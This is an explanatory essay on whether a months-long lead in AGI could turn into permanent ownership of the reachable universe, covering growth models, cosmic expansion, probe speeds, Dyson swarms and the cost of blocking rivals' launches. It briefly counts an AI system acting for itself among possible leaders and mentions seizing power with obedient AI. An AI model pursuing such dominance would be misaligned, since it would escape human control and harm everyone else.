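# Can a lead in AGI on Earth become a permanent share of the reachable universe?

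## Why might a lead on Earth decide who owns distant galaxies?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people on the vast majority of cognitive tasks. *AGI*, a briefing from METR, which evaluates AI models, gives this definition, though others differ at the edges. Superintelligence means AI far beyond that level. Some writers on the long-term future argue that whoever gets AGI first, even by months, could come to own most of the galaxies that anything sent from Earth can ever reach. The argument draws on economics, spaceflight, cosmology and the theory of war, and a reader can accept one part of it and reject another.

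The leader is the actor that gets AGI first, whether a state, a company, an alliance or an AI system acting for itself. A follower is any rival that gets it later. The lead, Δ, is the time between the leader and the follower reaching the same stage. Δ can change. A leader six months ahead at AGI might be two months or three years ahead by the time anyone is ready to leave the solar system.

A probe is an uncrewed craft that can land in another star system and use the material there to build industry and more probes. Nobody has built one. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, estimated what one might look like by comparing it with existing self-copying things, such as bacteria and acorns. They assumed a self-copying payload of 30 grams, plus a rocket to slow it down on arrival, and set an upper limit of 500 tonnes for the payload in case their guess was far too optimistic.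 They also assumed that a Dyson swarm, many solar collectors orbiting a star and capturing much of its light, would power the launch of probes in bulk. The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and Earth intercepts roughly one part in two billion of that.

### The chain of premises

Most of the argument appears in two essays from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to AGI. It has five steps.

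1. AGI speeds up technology and, after it, industry.
2. The leader turns its lead in time into a material advantage over the follower, and that advantage grows.
3. The leader launches probes to other stars and galaxies before anyone else does.
4. Whoever launches first arrives first.
5. Whoever arrives first keeps what it has reached.

The case for the first step is the most detailed. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimated that the research effort AI systems could supply was growing about 25-fold a year, against about 4% a year for human researchers. Once AI supplies as much research effort as humans do, the total grows at roughly the AI rate. Allowing for ideas getting harder to find and researchers getting in each other's way, they calculate that a century's worth of progress in ten years would take about a 600-fold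 rise in research effort, close to doubling every year. In their conservative scenario, effort rises ten million-fold over the decade. Slow experiments and scarce equipment would offset some of that increase, but they still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

If robots can then build more robots, mines and power plants, industry can grow without waiting for more human workers. This is called the industrial explosion, and Forethought suggests that output might double every few years or even every few months. This claim is less secure than the one about research, because people would have to help build the first capable robots, and nobody knows how long that would take.

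The second step needs more than fast growth. If two economies double at the same steady pace, the one that started earlier stays ahead by a constant factor, which shrinks if the follower copies the leader's inventions. Forethought gives two reasons why the gap might widen instead. First, if the growth rate keeps rising, a fixed lead in time becomes an ever larger ratio of output. Second, the leader could take more land, or its equivalent off Earth. Russia, partly through better military technology, expanded its territory about 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, and kept most of its power through several changes of regime. A leader that took the asteroids and sunlight first could become far larger than everyone else without using force.

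At the extreme, a lead becomes a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 2014 as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a short encyclopedia entry, points out that this depends on the opposition, so a technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient now. It also takes more than the ability to destroy everyone, since the dominant party may have to be safe from attack itself.

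Launching first would take little energy by the standards of a Dyson swarm, so the leader would not need to be overwhelmingly rich, but it would have to want to go. A leader busy with its own affairs, or afraid of sending out machines it could never recall, might wait while a poorer but more single-minded follower launched. A treaty could also hold everyone back, and Forethought recommends one requiring a high degree of international consent for missions beyond the solar system.

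The fourth step holds only if the follower's probes are no faster and the leader's survive the trip. Dust is one hazard. At 99% of the speed of light, a speck weighing about a billionth of a gram could wreck a probe, and Armstrong and Sandberg allowed for 40 launches per galaxy to be confident that one would get through.

The fifth step concerns ownership. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), also by MacAskill, bases it on the possibility that star systems are defence-dominant, meaning that holding one takes far fewer resources than capturing it. If so, a "finders keepers" rule would give the long-term future to whichever groups were strongest when settlement began. MacAskill also mentions other rules, including an auction, which would favour whoever was richest at the time, and a deliberate allocation scheme, which might be a bad one.

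He calls the result lock-in, using a definition from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature of the world is locked in at some moment if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterward, with far fewer outcomes still having a real chance. Ownership could be locked in even if owners later traded star systems or gave them away, as long as the final distribution followed closely from the first one. On this definition, lock-in could even happen on launch day, billions of years before most of the probes land, if the probes were nearly certain both to arrive and to hold what they reach.

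Any of the five steps can fail while the others hold, and the effect on the conclusion depends on which one fails. Suppose the leader never gains a growing material advantage, and the follower's industry is just as large but one day behind. The leader still takes everything if launching first means arriving first and arriving first means keeping what it reaches. If the leader does outgrow everyone but star systems are easy to capture, early arrival matters little and later strength matters more. A leader with a decisive strategic advantage on Earth needs neither of the last two steps, because it can stop the follower from launching at all. The leader could therefore win through either timing or power on Earth, and an objection to the first route, such as that the follower could build faster probes, may not apply to the second.

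### How many galaxies can anyone reach?

Space is expanding, and the expansion is speeding up. Gravity holds together our own small cluster of 55 galaxies, the Local Group, but everything beyond it is getting farther away. If space were not expanding, a traveller with enough time could reach any galaxy, and "most of the galaxies" would have no clear meaning.

Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, works out what this does to travel. Cosmologists measure large distances on a grid that stretches along with space, so that distant galaxies stay at roughly fixed positions on it. They call these comoving distances. A ray of light always moves at the same speed past whatever is next to it, but as the grid stretches, the ray covers less and less of the grid each year. If a(t) is the size of space at time t compared with its size today, light covers 1/a(t) comoving light years per year. Its total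 reach is the sum of that over all future time:

reach = ∫ c dt / a(t), from now to infinity.

In the standard model of cosmology, lengths will eventually double about every 12 billion years, which limits how much of the grid light can ever cover. If doubling at that pace began today, light would cover about 8.7 billion light years of the grid in the first 12 billion years, and the distance added would halve in each later period of the same length. The total would never pass 17.3 billion light years. The actual limit is a little lower, 16.5 billion light years, because space is currently expanding somewhat faster than that eventual pace.

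Ord calls the sphere with this radius the affectable universe and estimates that it contains about 20 billion galaxies. That is less than 5% of the galaxies in the observable universe, and the rest are already beyond anyone's reach.

Probes travel slower than light, which sharply reduces the number of galaxies they can reach. A probe that maintains a fixed fraction of light speed covers that fraction of the distance light could. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so a probe limited to 10% of light speed can reach only a thousandth of the galaxies that light could. Expansion gradually slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies it passes, so to maintain its speed it would have to fire its engines again or stop along the way and relaunch. Armstrong and Sandberg instead assumed that probes get one push at the start and coast until they brake, and they chose three probe speeds based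 on what three kinds of braking rocket could manage.

| Launch speed (share of light speed) | Braking rocket | Farthest reach if coasting | Galaxies reached if coasting (Armstrong and Sandberg) | Galaxies reached if speed is kept up (calculated from Ord's total) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | nuclear fission | 4.0 billion light years | 116 million | 2.5 billion |
| 80% | nuclear fusion | 7.6 billion light years | 762 million | 10 billion |
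| 99% | antimatter | 13.3 billion light years | 4.13 billion | 19 billion |

The last two columns differ by a factor of more than 20 in the top row and less than 5 in the bottom one. Part of the gap arises because the coasting column counts only "bright" galaxies, while the other uses a newer, denser estimate that includes more of the faint ones. The rest comes from coasting, which halves the distance reached at 50% of light speed and so cuts the volume by a factor of about eight. Forethought uses a round figure of 10 billion reachable galaxies. The exact count matters little for an argument about shares, but speed matters a good deal because an actor with faster spacecraft can reach galaxies that a slower one never will.

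All of this assumes that the expansion keeps accelerating. Cosmologists describe dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, by a number w, its pressure divided by its energy density. The standard model sets w at exactly −1. Any value between −1 and −1/3 still leaves a finite number of reachable galaxies. Above −1/3, there would be no limit to how far travellers could go. Below −1, the expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies and even atoms. When Ord wrote, measurements put w within about 10% of −1, which suggests but doesn't prove that the number of reachable galaxies is finite.

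Alien civilisations may also occupy some of the reachable universe. In Forethought's essay on path-dependence, MacAskill gives roughly even odds that they would eventually settle our part of the cosmos if nobody from Earth did. The figures in the table are therefore upper limits on what a leader and its followers could divide.

### What does a year of delay cost?

The reachable sphere has a radius of 16.5 billion light years, which shrinks by about one light year every year. This reduces its volume by about one part in 5 billion, or about three galaxies. According to Ord, the loss would be 0.02% after a million years, 2% after 100 million, and about 20% after a billion. It would take some 150 billion years for the Local Group to be all that was left. The proportions are nearly the same for any travel speed from 2% of light speed upwards.

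Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, rejected a "grand strategy of haste", arguing that the relative loss from delay is what matters. Three galaxies a year is an enormous amount of material, but it is only about one part in 5 billion of what can be reached. A year's delay is worthwhile if it makes the probes faster by that proportion, raises the chance of surviving until launch by as much, or makes whatever people build in each galaxy very slightly better. A civilisation with no competitors could deliberate for a million years and lose only a small fraction of the galaxies within reach.

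If two actors launch from the solar system at the same speed, one year apart, and whoever reaches a galaxy first keeps it, the follower gets none, because it reaches every galaxy a year after the leader. If both travel at close to the speed of light, the follower's year of delay loses it about three galaxies to the expansion of the universe and about 20 billion to the leader.

That is the most extreme case, and it depends on the two most doubtful steps in the argument, but the contrast holds under much weaker assumptions. If a follower one year behind lost only 1% of the reachable galaxies, a lone civilisation would have to wait 50 million years to lose as many to the expansion of space. Almost any effect of rivalry, if there is one at all, would therefore be far larger than the effect of delay itself. An actor without rivals could spend extra years on testing and lose almost nothing, but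 a competitor may lose more by doing so than by any other choice.

The two losses differ in kind as well as size, because a galaxy that a rival reaches first still gets used, while nobody from Earth can ever use one that has passed over the horizon. How much it matters that a rival gets there first depends on how different the rivals are, and on whether one cares about the future in general or about one's own part in it. Two actors who wanted much the same things could let either one go first, or they could spend a million years checking the probes together and lose 0.02% of the reachable galaxies to the delay.

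## How large does a lead of months become inside the solar system?

The value of a lead in time depends on how much the leader can build before the follower reaches the same stage. If the follower repeats the leader's growth exactly, but a time Δ later, the ratio of their sizes is the factor by which the leader has grown over the last Δ.

Suppose both start at the same size, Y0, and double every T years. After t years the leader has Y0 × 2^(t/T) and the follower has Y0 × 2^((t − Δ)/T). Dividing one by the other gives

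leader ÷ follower = 2^(Δ/T).

The starting size and the date both cancel out. Only the number of doublings that fit inside the lead matters.

| Doubling time | Ratio with a six-month lead | Ratio with a one-year lead | Leader's share of the total with a one-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 64 | 4,096 | 99.98% |
| 1 year | 1.4 | 2 | 67% |
| 5 years | 1.07 | 1.15 | 53% |

The researcher Carl Shulman argues in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)* that once machines do all the work, an economy grows as fast as it can copy its own parts. Some complex organisms copy themselves in days, so a machine economy might do so in months. He also suggests that even people who favour fast growth might settle for doubling every year, to leave more time for dealing with the dangers. Slowing from monthly to yearly doubling would reduce the advantage from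 a one-year lead from 4,096-fold to twofold.

The five-year row is close to an older estimate that didn't rely on AGI. *Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017) calculated that as little as 12 tonnes of equipment, landed on the Moon over about 20 years, could grow into a self-sustaining industry of 156 tonnes with 60 humanoid robots. That is a 13-fold increase, or roughly one doubling every five and a half years. At that pace a lead of a few months gives little advantage, though the paper's most optimistic case reached 40,000 tonnes.

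The formula assumes that the two actors start with the same amount of industry. If the follower starts with ten times as much, a one-year lead at monthly doubling still leaves the leader about 410 times larger. At yearly doubling, the same lead leaves the follower five times larger.

Growth also has to stop eventually, and a lead outlasts it only if the leader has used the lead to take something the follower would otherwise have had. If each actor owned half the solar system from the start, the leader would fill its half and stop, and the follower would catch up by filling the other half a year later. If both draw on a common stock instead, the stock runs out while the leader is still ahead, and their shares stay in the ratio they had reached by then.

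### What if growth keeps speeding up?

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson makes a detailed economic case that one country could leave the others behind. He sets aside military action because he wants to know whether a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone.

He expects growth after AGI to be faster than exponential, because income spent on AI and robot workers would produce more income to spend on still more of them. He represents this with a hyperbolic curve:

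Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

Here Y0 is the starting output and k is a constant. The curve assumes that an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. If a leader initially grows at 5% a year and a follower half its size grows at 2.5%, the leader is three times as large after 10 years, five times after 15 years, and 21 times after 19 years. At 20 years the formula gives the leader infinite output, which is impossible, so the curve can only describe the period before physical limits slow growth.

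A lead in time behaves differently from a lead in size. If the leader is τ years away from the point where the formula breaks down, its output is 1/(kτ). A follower on the same curve, Δ behind, has 1/(k(τ + Δ)), so the ratio is

leader ÷ follower = 1 + Δ/τ.

With a one-year lead, the leader's output is 1.1 times the follower's when the leader is ten years from the breakdown point, 2 times when it is one year away, and 13 times when it is a month away. The ratio grows even though the lead stays at one year. But the leader would produce 99% of their combined output only about four days before the breakdown point, and real limits would probably slow growth before then. In the earlier example, the follower was half the leader's size, which put it 20 years behind on the same curve. Hyperbolic growth can fairly easily turn a 20-year lead into dominance, but it does much less with a lead of months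 until growth itself is happening over months.

Davidson estimates that output would have to double every couple of years for one country to make up the vast majority of the world economy this way. He thinks doubling times of weeks are plausible at the limits of technology, but acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

### Why the leader might not pull away

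The curve treats each country as a closed economy. Countries that trade with each other grow more like a single unit, so the largest trading bloc pulls ahead, rather than the largest country. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If all the other countries traded freely with each other, they would form a bloc three times its size and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a leader needs more than half of world output before it can pull ahead without trading with the others.

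He thinks a leader in AI could get there. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The US share is now about a quarter, so it can't itself rise eightfold, but the ratio of American output to everyone else's could, from 1:3 to 8:3, which would make the US share 73%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

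But no country makes everything it needs. ASML, a Dutch company, makes machines essential to advanced chips, and a leader that cut itself off would have to work out how to make them. Davidson supposes that a sudden break in trade cuts output everywhere to a third. A leader that began with more than half of world output would still have more than half. Recovery would take about 1.6 doublings, which is seven weeks if output doubles monthly or 19 months if it doubles yearly. The leader could also loosen its ties gradually, or bargain for better terms, since it could walk away.

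That reply holds only if the damage is shared. A leader with 60% of world output would fall below half if it lost more than a third of its own production while everyone else's output stayed the same. Its dependence on foreign suppliers could therefore matter more than its size.

Davidson finds copying the hardest objection to answer. Japan and China grew quickly in the twentieth century partly by adopting technology that other countries had already paid to develop. OpenAI's announcement of its reasoning model o1 included a graph of how performance improved with more computation, and he thinks the graph alone made similar models much easier to build. A rival can also train on the outputs of a model it has paid to use, steal files, or take apart a robot it has bought.

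Ordinary business would spread the technology even without spies. AGI provides cheap thinking, but most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States. American AI companies would compete to sell their services to a German manufacturer, for example, whose workers would follow AI instructions to build better robots with their existing machines. Those robots could then build the next generation in Germany. Davidson therefore expects most manufacturing after AGI to happen outside the United States, even if the United States has a large lead in AI.

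Stopping this would take a large effort by a government, which would have to block sales that made its own country richer. He sees two main ways it might happen. A small group could seize power and use obedient AI to control the economy, or the United States and its allies could try to outgrow authoritarian countries by extending their existing controls on chip exports. A bloc led by China could use the same strategy against the United States and its allies.

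Davidson's last objection is that people might refuse to join a bloc if they foresee that some of its members could later outgrow the rest. If 51 of 100 people with equal shares of the economy form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of those 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. Davidson gives several reasons why people might join anyway. The two he finds especially convincing are that a common ideology could hold a bloc together and that a national government could stop part of its own country from breaking away.

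He concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He is unsure whether any country would make that effort.

### A model of growth against copying

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), written for RAND, an American research organisation, presents a formal model of this contest. The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in technology quality, AI adoption and amount of hardware. The gaps are logarithms, so zero means the two are equal and about 0.7 means the leader has twice as much.

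Write q for the gap in quality and u for the gap in use. In simplified notation, the equation for quality is

dq/dt = φ + λq + βu.

φ is the leader's head start, which fades after a set number of months. β measures how much the leader learns from using AI more widely. λ describes how the quality gap changes on its own. If λ is negative, copying gradually closes the gap, and a value of −0.14 would halve it in about five years. If λ is positive, better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster than the follower can copy it. At 0.5, the highest value in the model, q doubles every 17 months with the other terms left out. Because q is the logarithm of the quality ratio, the ratio squares each time q doubles, so a twofold advantage becomes fourfold, then 16-fold, then 256-fold.

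The leader can pull away even if λ is negative. Better technology leads to wider use, with strength ρ, and wider use then improves the technology. If hardware is plentiful, the gaps in technology and use grow together whenever βρ is greater than the product of the rates at which each would shrink by itself. Scarce hardware limits how widely the leader can use its AI, but the leader can spend its higher income on more chips and data centres. The shortage can then protect the leader, because the poorer follower can't afford to keep up.

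Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, drawing most of the unknown numbers at random from wide ranges. The two blocs converged in about a fifth of them, and that share hardly changed with the length of the head start. Roughly half the simulations produced a 100-fold income gap within 20 years. How quickly investment responded to higher productivity made some difference.

| Head start | Runs reaching a 100-fold gap, fast investment | Runs reaching a 100-fold gap, slow investment |
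|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

Making the head start eight times as long raised the chance of a 100-fold gap by only 16 to 20 percentage points. Whether AI progress fed on itself (a positive λ) mattered far more. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 had a positive λ. The model drew λ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62% of all runs, or 2,500, would have had a positive value. So nearly 80% of the runs with a positive λ reached a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5% of the rest.

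The overall share of runs ending in dominance is therefore a poor guide to how likely dominance is, because it depends mostly on the range chosen for λ. The upper part of that range has no historical precedent. Sytsma arrived at the limit of 0.5 by supposing that automated research makes AI software progress four times faster, that half of this progress matters for the wider economy, and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. The last two figures are assumptions, and changing either would change the limit.

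The cause of the gap also affects what a follower can do about it. Sytsma tested a package of restrictions on the leader's chips, supply chains and new infrastructure that began once the leader had become five times richer. At medium strength, the package prevented a 100-fold gap in 68% of the cases where λ was negative, but in only 6% of those where λ was positive. Acting earlier helped in both groups.

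The model assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly and that its owners can control it, and it has no explicit trade in goods between the blocs. It also keeps the strength of copying constant however far apart the blocs get. Sytsma notes that if copying became easier as the gap widened, the gap would eventually level off, though perhaps at a very large size. Growth in the model is much slower than in Shulman's fastest case. Where progress fed on itself, the leader took about ten years on average to reach a 100-fold gap, whereas a seven-month lead at steady monthly doubling would give a 128-fold gap.

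### Could six months be enough?

Sytsma cites Daniel Kokotajlo, who argued in 2019 that one actor could gain a decisive advantage even if technology improved gradually. If he is right, a further question is whether a small country or a single company could outgrow everyone else after reaching superintelligence six months early.

Davidson calculates how much physical capital a company could build with a nine-month lead. The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital, such as factories and machines, and he generously assumes that the company has already acquired $1 trillion of it. If that capital doubled every month, it would be worth $512 trillion after nine months, more than everyone else's combined. If it doubled once a year, his own estimate for the period just after AGI, it would reach only about $1.7 trillion. With a six-month lead, the company's capital would have to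 double every three weeks to exceed everyone else's.

At first he thought this unlikely, though surprisingly plausible. He later decided the calculation should begin after a software intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves AI software without needing many more chips. The company would have much better AI when it started building, so very fast doubling would be more plausible.

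If technology advanced 100 times faster than it does now, a six-month lead would amount to 50 years of progress, and an army with weapons 50 years ahead could probably defeat a much larger one. The leading company could also fund its growth by selling software, films and new drugs. It could spend the income on raw materials and factories while keeping its best AI and robots for itself. By the time a rival also had superintelligence, the company might already have more industrial capacity than the rest of the world combined.

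But software might improve quickly and then stall, leaving years of ordinary construction. A follower that caught up in software after six months would have most of those years to catch up in building factories. The leader would also need help from existing companies, and some could charge a great deal for it. ASML could refuse a poor offer, wait six months and work with the follower instead. Governments could tax whatever the leader built on their territory.

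The leader might try to get around ASML by hiring its staff, buying the company or going directly to its suppliers. But some of ASML's knowledge exists only in people's heads or on machines that aren't connected to the internet, and its factories contain many years of its suppliers' output. Even a superintelligent system could need months to reproduce both, and the leader has only months. However, ASML's bargaining power depends on another customer appearing soon. If the leader could sabotage its rivals and remain the only one with superintelligence for years, ASML would gain little leverage by threatening to wait.

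People who disagree about the six-month case therefore disagree mainly about how far AI can improve through software alone, how quickly robots can then build more robots, and how long the leader's monopoly would last. They also disagree about how much of the profit would go to companies like ASML. Money would help those companies only if they could buy advanced AI or spacecraft with it, and the leader might refuse to sell either.

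Comparisons between today's AI developers measure only part of such a lead. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model in January 2025, and it appeared to match the best American models at a fraction of the cost. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a companion essay to Sytsma's report of the same name, points out that catching up in what AI can do isn't the same as catching up economically. The gap in months between two models is usually the time between their reaching the same score on a set of tests. It leaves out how many copies each developer can run and whether anyone has robots for them to control. It can also miss models that a company uses internally but hasn't released. And a three-month gap could mean almost no difference in output at current growth rates, but an eightfold difference if output ever doubled every month.

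### From the Earth to the Sun's whole output

Waste heat limits how much energy an economy can use on Earth. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman puts human energy use on the scale of 10¹³ watts and the sunlight reaching the top of the atmosphere at about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts. He thinks capturing 5% or 10% of that sunlight would come close to the most the planet could sustain. That would be 1,000 to 2,000 times present use, or about ten doublings. Reaching the Sun's whole output from present use would take about 45 doublings.

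| Doubling time | Time from present energy use to Earth's limit | Time from present energy use to the Sun's whole output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 10 months | just under 4 years |
| 1 year | 10 years | 45 years |
| 5 years | 50 years | 225 years |

In the top row, a leader a year ahead could reach Earth's limit before the follower had begun. It might then have a decisive strategic advantage without having built anything in space. In the other two rows, growth on Earth would last much longer than the initial lead, so the follower would have years to copy or buy what it lacked.

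A leader could also get ahead by taking the sunlight and asteroids first, but Davidson isn't convinced that a country with 60% of world output could take more than 60% of the solar system, especially if other countries realised that this would leave them powerless. He leaves open whether arriving first would give some winner-takes-all advantage.

Space could still make a lead permanent without any such advantage. Suppose that better technology has given one country 90% of world output. Eventually it will run out of important things to invent, the others will catch up, and its share will fall. If the countries divide the solar system in proportion to output before the others catch up, the leader gets 90% of the sunlight and raw material. Even if the others later learn everything it knows, they will have only 10% of the resources to use that knowledge on. If the countries waited until everyone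 had caught up, the same rule would give the leader a much smaller share.

The largest resource at stake is the Sun's light. A Dyson swarm capturing just 0.1% of it would collect 3.8 × 10²³ watts before losses in the collectors, roughly 40 billion times present human energy use and about 2 million times all the sunlight that reaches Earth. Building more power stations on Earth could not match that.

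The time needed to build a swarm is very uncertain. Armstrong and Sandberg described dismantling Mercury for material and using the energy from each batch of collectors to mine more. They estimated that this would take 31 years, with most of the mining in the last four. Their plan allowed five years to turn mined material into working collectors. Each batch had to produce enough energy to build a far larger one, because a swarm that only doubled every five years would grow about 70-fold in 31 years, nowhere near enough to use up a planet.

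A shorter construction time would speed this up considerably, and robots designed by AGI might make collectors in weeks or days. But a shortage of some material needed for computers or engines could hold everything back, and so could the difficulty of getting rid of heat. Much of the technology doesn't exist yet. No one has run an asteroid mine that makes its own replacement parts, let alone one that copies itself while exposed to radiation for years.

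Suppose the leader's collectors grew 80-fold in area over the first four years and 150-fold over five. If the first batch cost $500 million, a follower starting four years later would need to spend $40 billion to match the leader immediately, and one starting five years later would need to spend $75 billion. A large state could find that much money, although it might not be able to build and launch so many collectors at once. If the collector area instead doubled every month, it would double 48 times in four years, and no amount of money would make up the difference.

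A follower would probably not wait four years if it understood what was happening. Any actor able to build self-copying industry in space could also build it on Earth, and would have strong reasons to start as soon as possible. So the long gaps in these examples are most likely when the follower lacks the technology or doesn't know the leader has begun. An asteroid-mining company could make collectors for its own use for some time without revealing that it planned to keep building them. The research and launches needed to create such an industry from nothing would be harder to hide.

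Someone other than the leader in AGI could also take the lead in space. A country that was behind on Earth might spend an unusually large share of its budget on space and start a swarm first. It might not keep that lead, because a rival with much better AI could build more efficient machines, or place its own collectors closer to the Sun, where they would shade the first country's.

Any rival would have some time to react. A swarm capturing 0.1% of the Sun's light has completed about 35 of its 45 doublings, but 99.9% of the light is still unused. Capturing the rest would take another ten years if the swarm doubled every year, but only ten months if it doubled every month.

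## Could the leader keep its rivals from leaving Earth?

A leader that could keep its rivals on Earth wouldn't have to worry about whose probes were faster, because its rivals couldn't send any. It would also outgrow them, because waste heat stops growth on Earth long before an industry in space runs out of sunlight. A leader using all of the Sun's light would have 20 to 40 billion times as much energy as a rival at Earth's heat limit, even if the rival's AI was just as good.

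*Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?* (Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse, 2026) estimates the cost of a lock-out, which would leave rivals with no viable way to gain a foothold in the space industry. Soft lock-out raises a rival's costs without using or threatening force, mainly by occupying scarce places first. Hard lock-out uses force to stop rivals from reaching space at all. Everett Dolman's 2002 book *Astropolitik* argued that control of Earth orbit would bring dominance on Earth, but Stone and colleagues know of no earlier estimate of what such a lock-out would cost.

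### Why launch is the chokepoint

A spacecraft that has got away from Earth can travel in any direction, so a blockade further out would have to cover the whole sky.

A first mover might instead try to close every route at once by filling low orbit with debris. Moorhouse examined this possibility in Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025). A rocket crosses the most crowded orbits in about eight minutes, and the number of fatal collisions to expect on the way is

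collisions per launch = F × A × T.

The chance of losing a rocket to debris is the rate at which dangerous fragments cross each square metre, multiplied by the area the rocket presents and the time it spends among them. With about 10⁻¹¹ fragments per square metre per second, an area of 100 square metres and 500 seconds, the chance is 5 × 10⁻⁷, or one lost rocket in every two million launches.

Moorhouse then supposed that a chain reaction of accidental collisions had made orbit 500,000 times as dangerous, which is towards the bad end of what he thought possible. Each launch would suffer 0.25 fatal collisions on average, and 78% of rockets would still get through. The cost per successful launch would rise by about 28%, and better shielding could reduce the losses.

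Satellites would fare much worse than rockets because they stay among the debris for years. On Moorhouse's figures, a typical satellite that couldn't dodge would now last 1,000 to 10,000 years before a fatal hit. If the danger were 500,000 times as great, it would last between 18 hours and a week. Debris would therefore do far more damage to a blockade run from orbit than to the rockets trying to get past it.

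He was somewhat more worried about an actor that first set up a self-sustaining base beyond Earth and then deliberately released fine debris. But small fragments soon fall out of low orbit, so the actor would have to keep replacing them, and shielding might still defeat the plan.

Rockets are more exposed before they reach orbit, because they launch from a fairly small number of known sites and are hard to hide. Forethought's *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?* points out that militaries have very likely already considered how to stop rockets during ascent, because they want to stop nuclear missiles while the engines are still burning.

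Launch sites on Earth are a chokepoint only while rivals depend on them. A rival with a self-sustaining factory on the Moon could build its next spacecraft there, and the leader would have to attack the factory to stop it. To work, a blockade of Earth would therefore have to begin before any rival has such a factory.

### Making space more expensive for rivals

A leader could fill the best orbits with its own data centres, build on the best lunar sites and take the most useful radio frequencies. In certain Earth orbits, a square metre of solar panel can collect five to seven times as much usable energy as on the ground. An orbit that follows the line between day and night stays in sunlight almost all the time, which suits data centres. On the Moon, a few ridges near the poles are sunlit for most of the year and lie close to craters that hold ice.

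Stone and colleagues estimate that such tactics could add $49–73 billion to a follower's costs on a build of about $1 trillion, or roughly 5–7%. An industry that doubles every year grows by that much in four or five weeks, and one that doubles every month does so in two or three days. Soft lock-out would therefore delay the follower slightly, but the follower would still get into space.

Launches are scarce too, and a leader that owned most of the world's rockets could refuse to sell rides on them. Forethought's podcast episode *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026) discusses why SpaceX could give the United States about 99% of global launch capacity once Starship, the company's very large reusable rocket, is flying. Starship has not reached that point yet. SpaceX caught a returning upper stage at its launch site for the first time in November 2026,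 but had not flown one twice, according to Foust's *Rolling their own* (2026).

SpaceX is also phasing out commercial flights of its older Falcon 9, and satellite operators increasingly believe that it will keep Starship mainly for its own missions. Foust reports that two companies have responded by deciding to build their own rockets. One of them, AST SpaceMobile, says it could start launching as soon as 2028. A large state that already has rockets could do the same with far more money. An owner of 1% of world capacity would have to double its capacity between six and seven times to match a rival with the other 99%, or more if the rival kept growing.

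The country with the most rockets might not be the leader in AGI or in industry. Parrack and Davidson also ask whether an American lead in space could compensate if China's industry grew faster on Earth. If it could, a follower that controlled space launch might keep the leader from leaving Earth.

### What would it cost to stop launches by force?

For hard lock-out, the study focuses on interceptors based in orbit that would destroy rockets as they climbed. Satellites in low orbit circle Earth roughly every 90 minutes, so at any moment most are far from a particular launch site. The leader therefore has to buy a great many interceptors to keep a few within reach of the site.

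Using existing launch and hardware costs, Stone and colleagues estimate that a system to attempt this would cost about $150–390 billion to set up, and $0.6–1.6 trillion in total over 20 years. The 20-year figure is roughly what it would cost to replace the whole system every five years. It averages $30–80 billion a year, which the United States could afford. The US missile defence programme Golden Dome would have similar capabilities, and they cite an estimate of $1.2 trillion for it over 20 years.

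Golden Dome revives the idea of putting interceptors in orbit, which FPRI's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) traces back to a US Air Force programme established in 1961. The idea received the most attention under Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, which led to a design called Brilliant Pebbles. FPRI considers the current programme more or less Brilliant Pebbles again, 35 years later. The United States never deployed Brilliant Pebbles, so nobody knows how well a full system would work against an opponent trying to defeat it.

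The study's cost estimate is for a system sized to counter today's fixed launch sites. A follower could build more sites or launch from ships, and the leader would then need more interceptors. Both sides' costs would also change during an industrial explosion, so the estimate is better evidence of whether a country could start such a project now than of whether it could win the later contest.

Rivals could respond by launching so many rockets in quick succession that the interceptors couldn't stop them all, by destroying the interceptors with anti-satellite weapons, or by threatening war on Earth.

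Numbers matter in the first case because a follower may need only one success. *Bootstrapping Space Industry* estimated that as little as 12 tonnes of equipment could start a self-sustaining industry on the Moon, and the Saturn V rockets of the Apollo programme could send more than 40 tonnes there in one flight. If each rocket has the same independent chance of being destroyed, the chance that at least one gets through is

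1 − pⁿ,

where p is the share of rockets that the system destroys and n is the number launched.

| Share of rockets destroyed | At least one of 10 gets through | At least one of 50 gets through | At least one of 200 gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65% | 99.5% | almost certain |
| 99% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 5% | 18% |

A defence that stopped 99% of nuclear missiles would be an extraordinary success, but the same success rate against space launches probably wouldn't keep a determined rival on Earth permanently. The leader could still look for whatever got through and destroy it before it had built much. To do that, it would have to watch the Moon and the asteroids as well as the launch sites, which the study's cost estimate doesn't cover.

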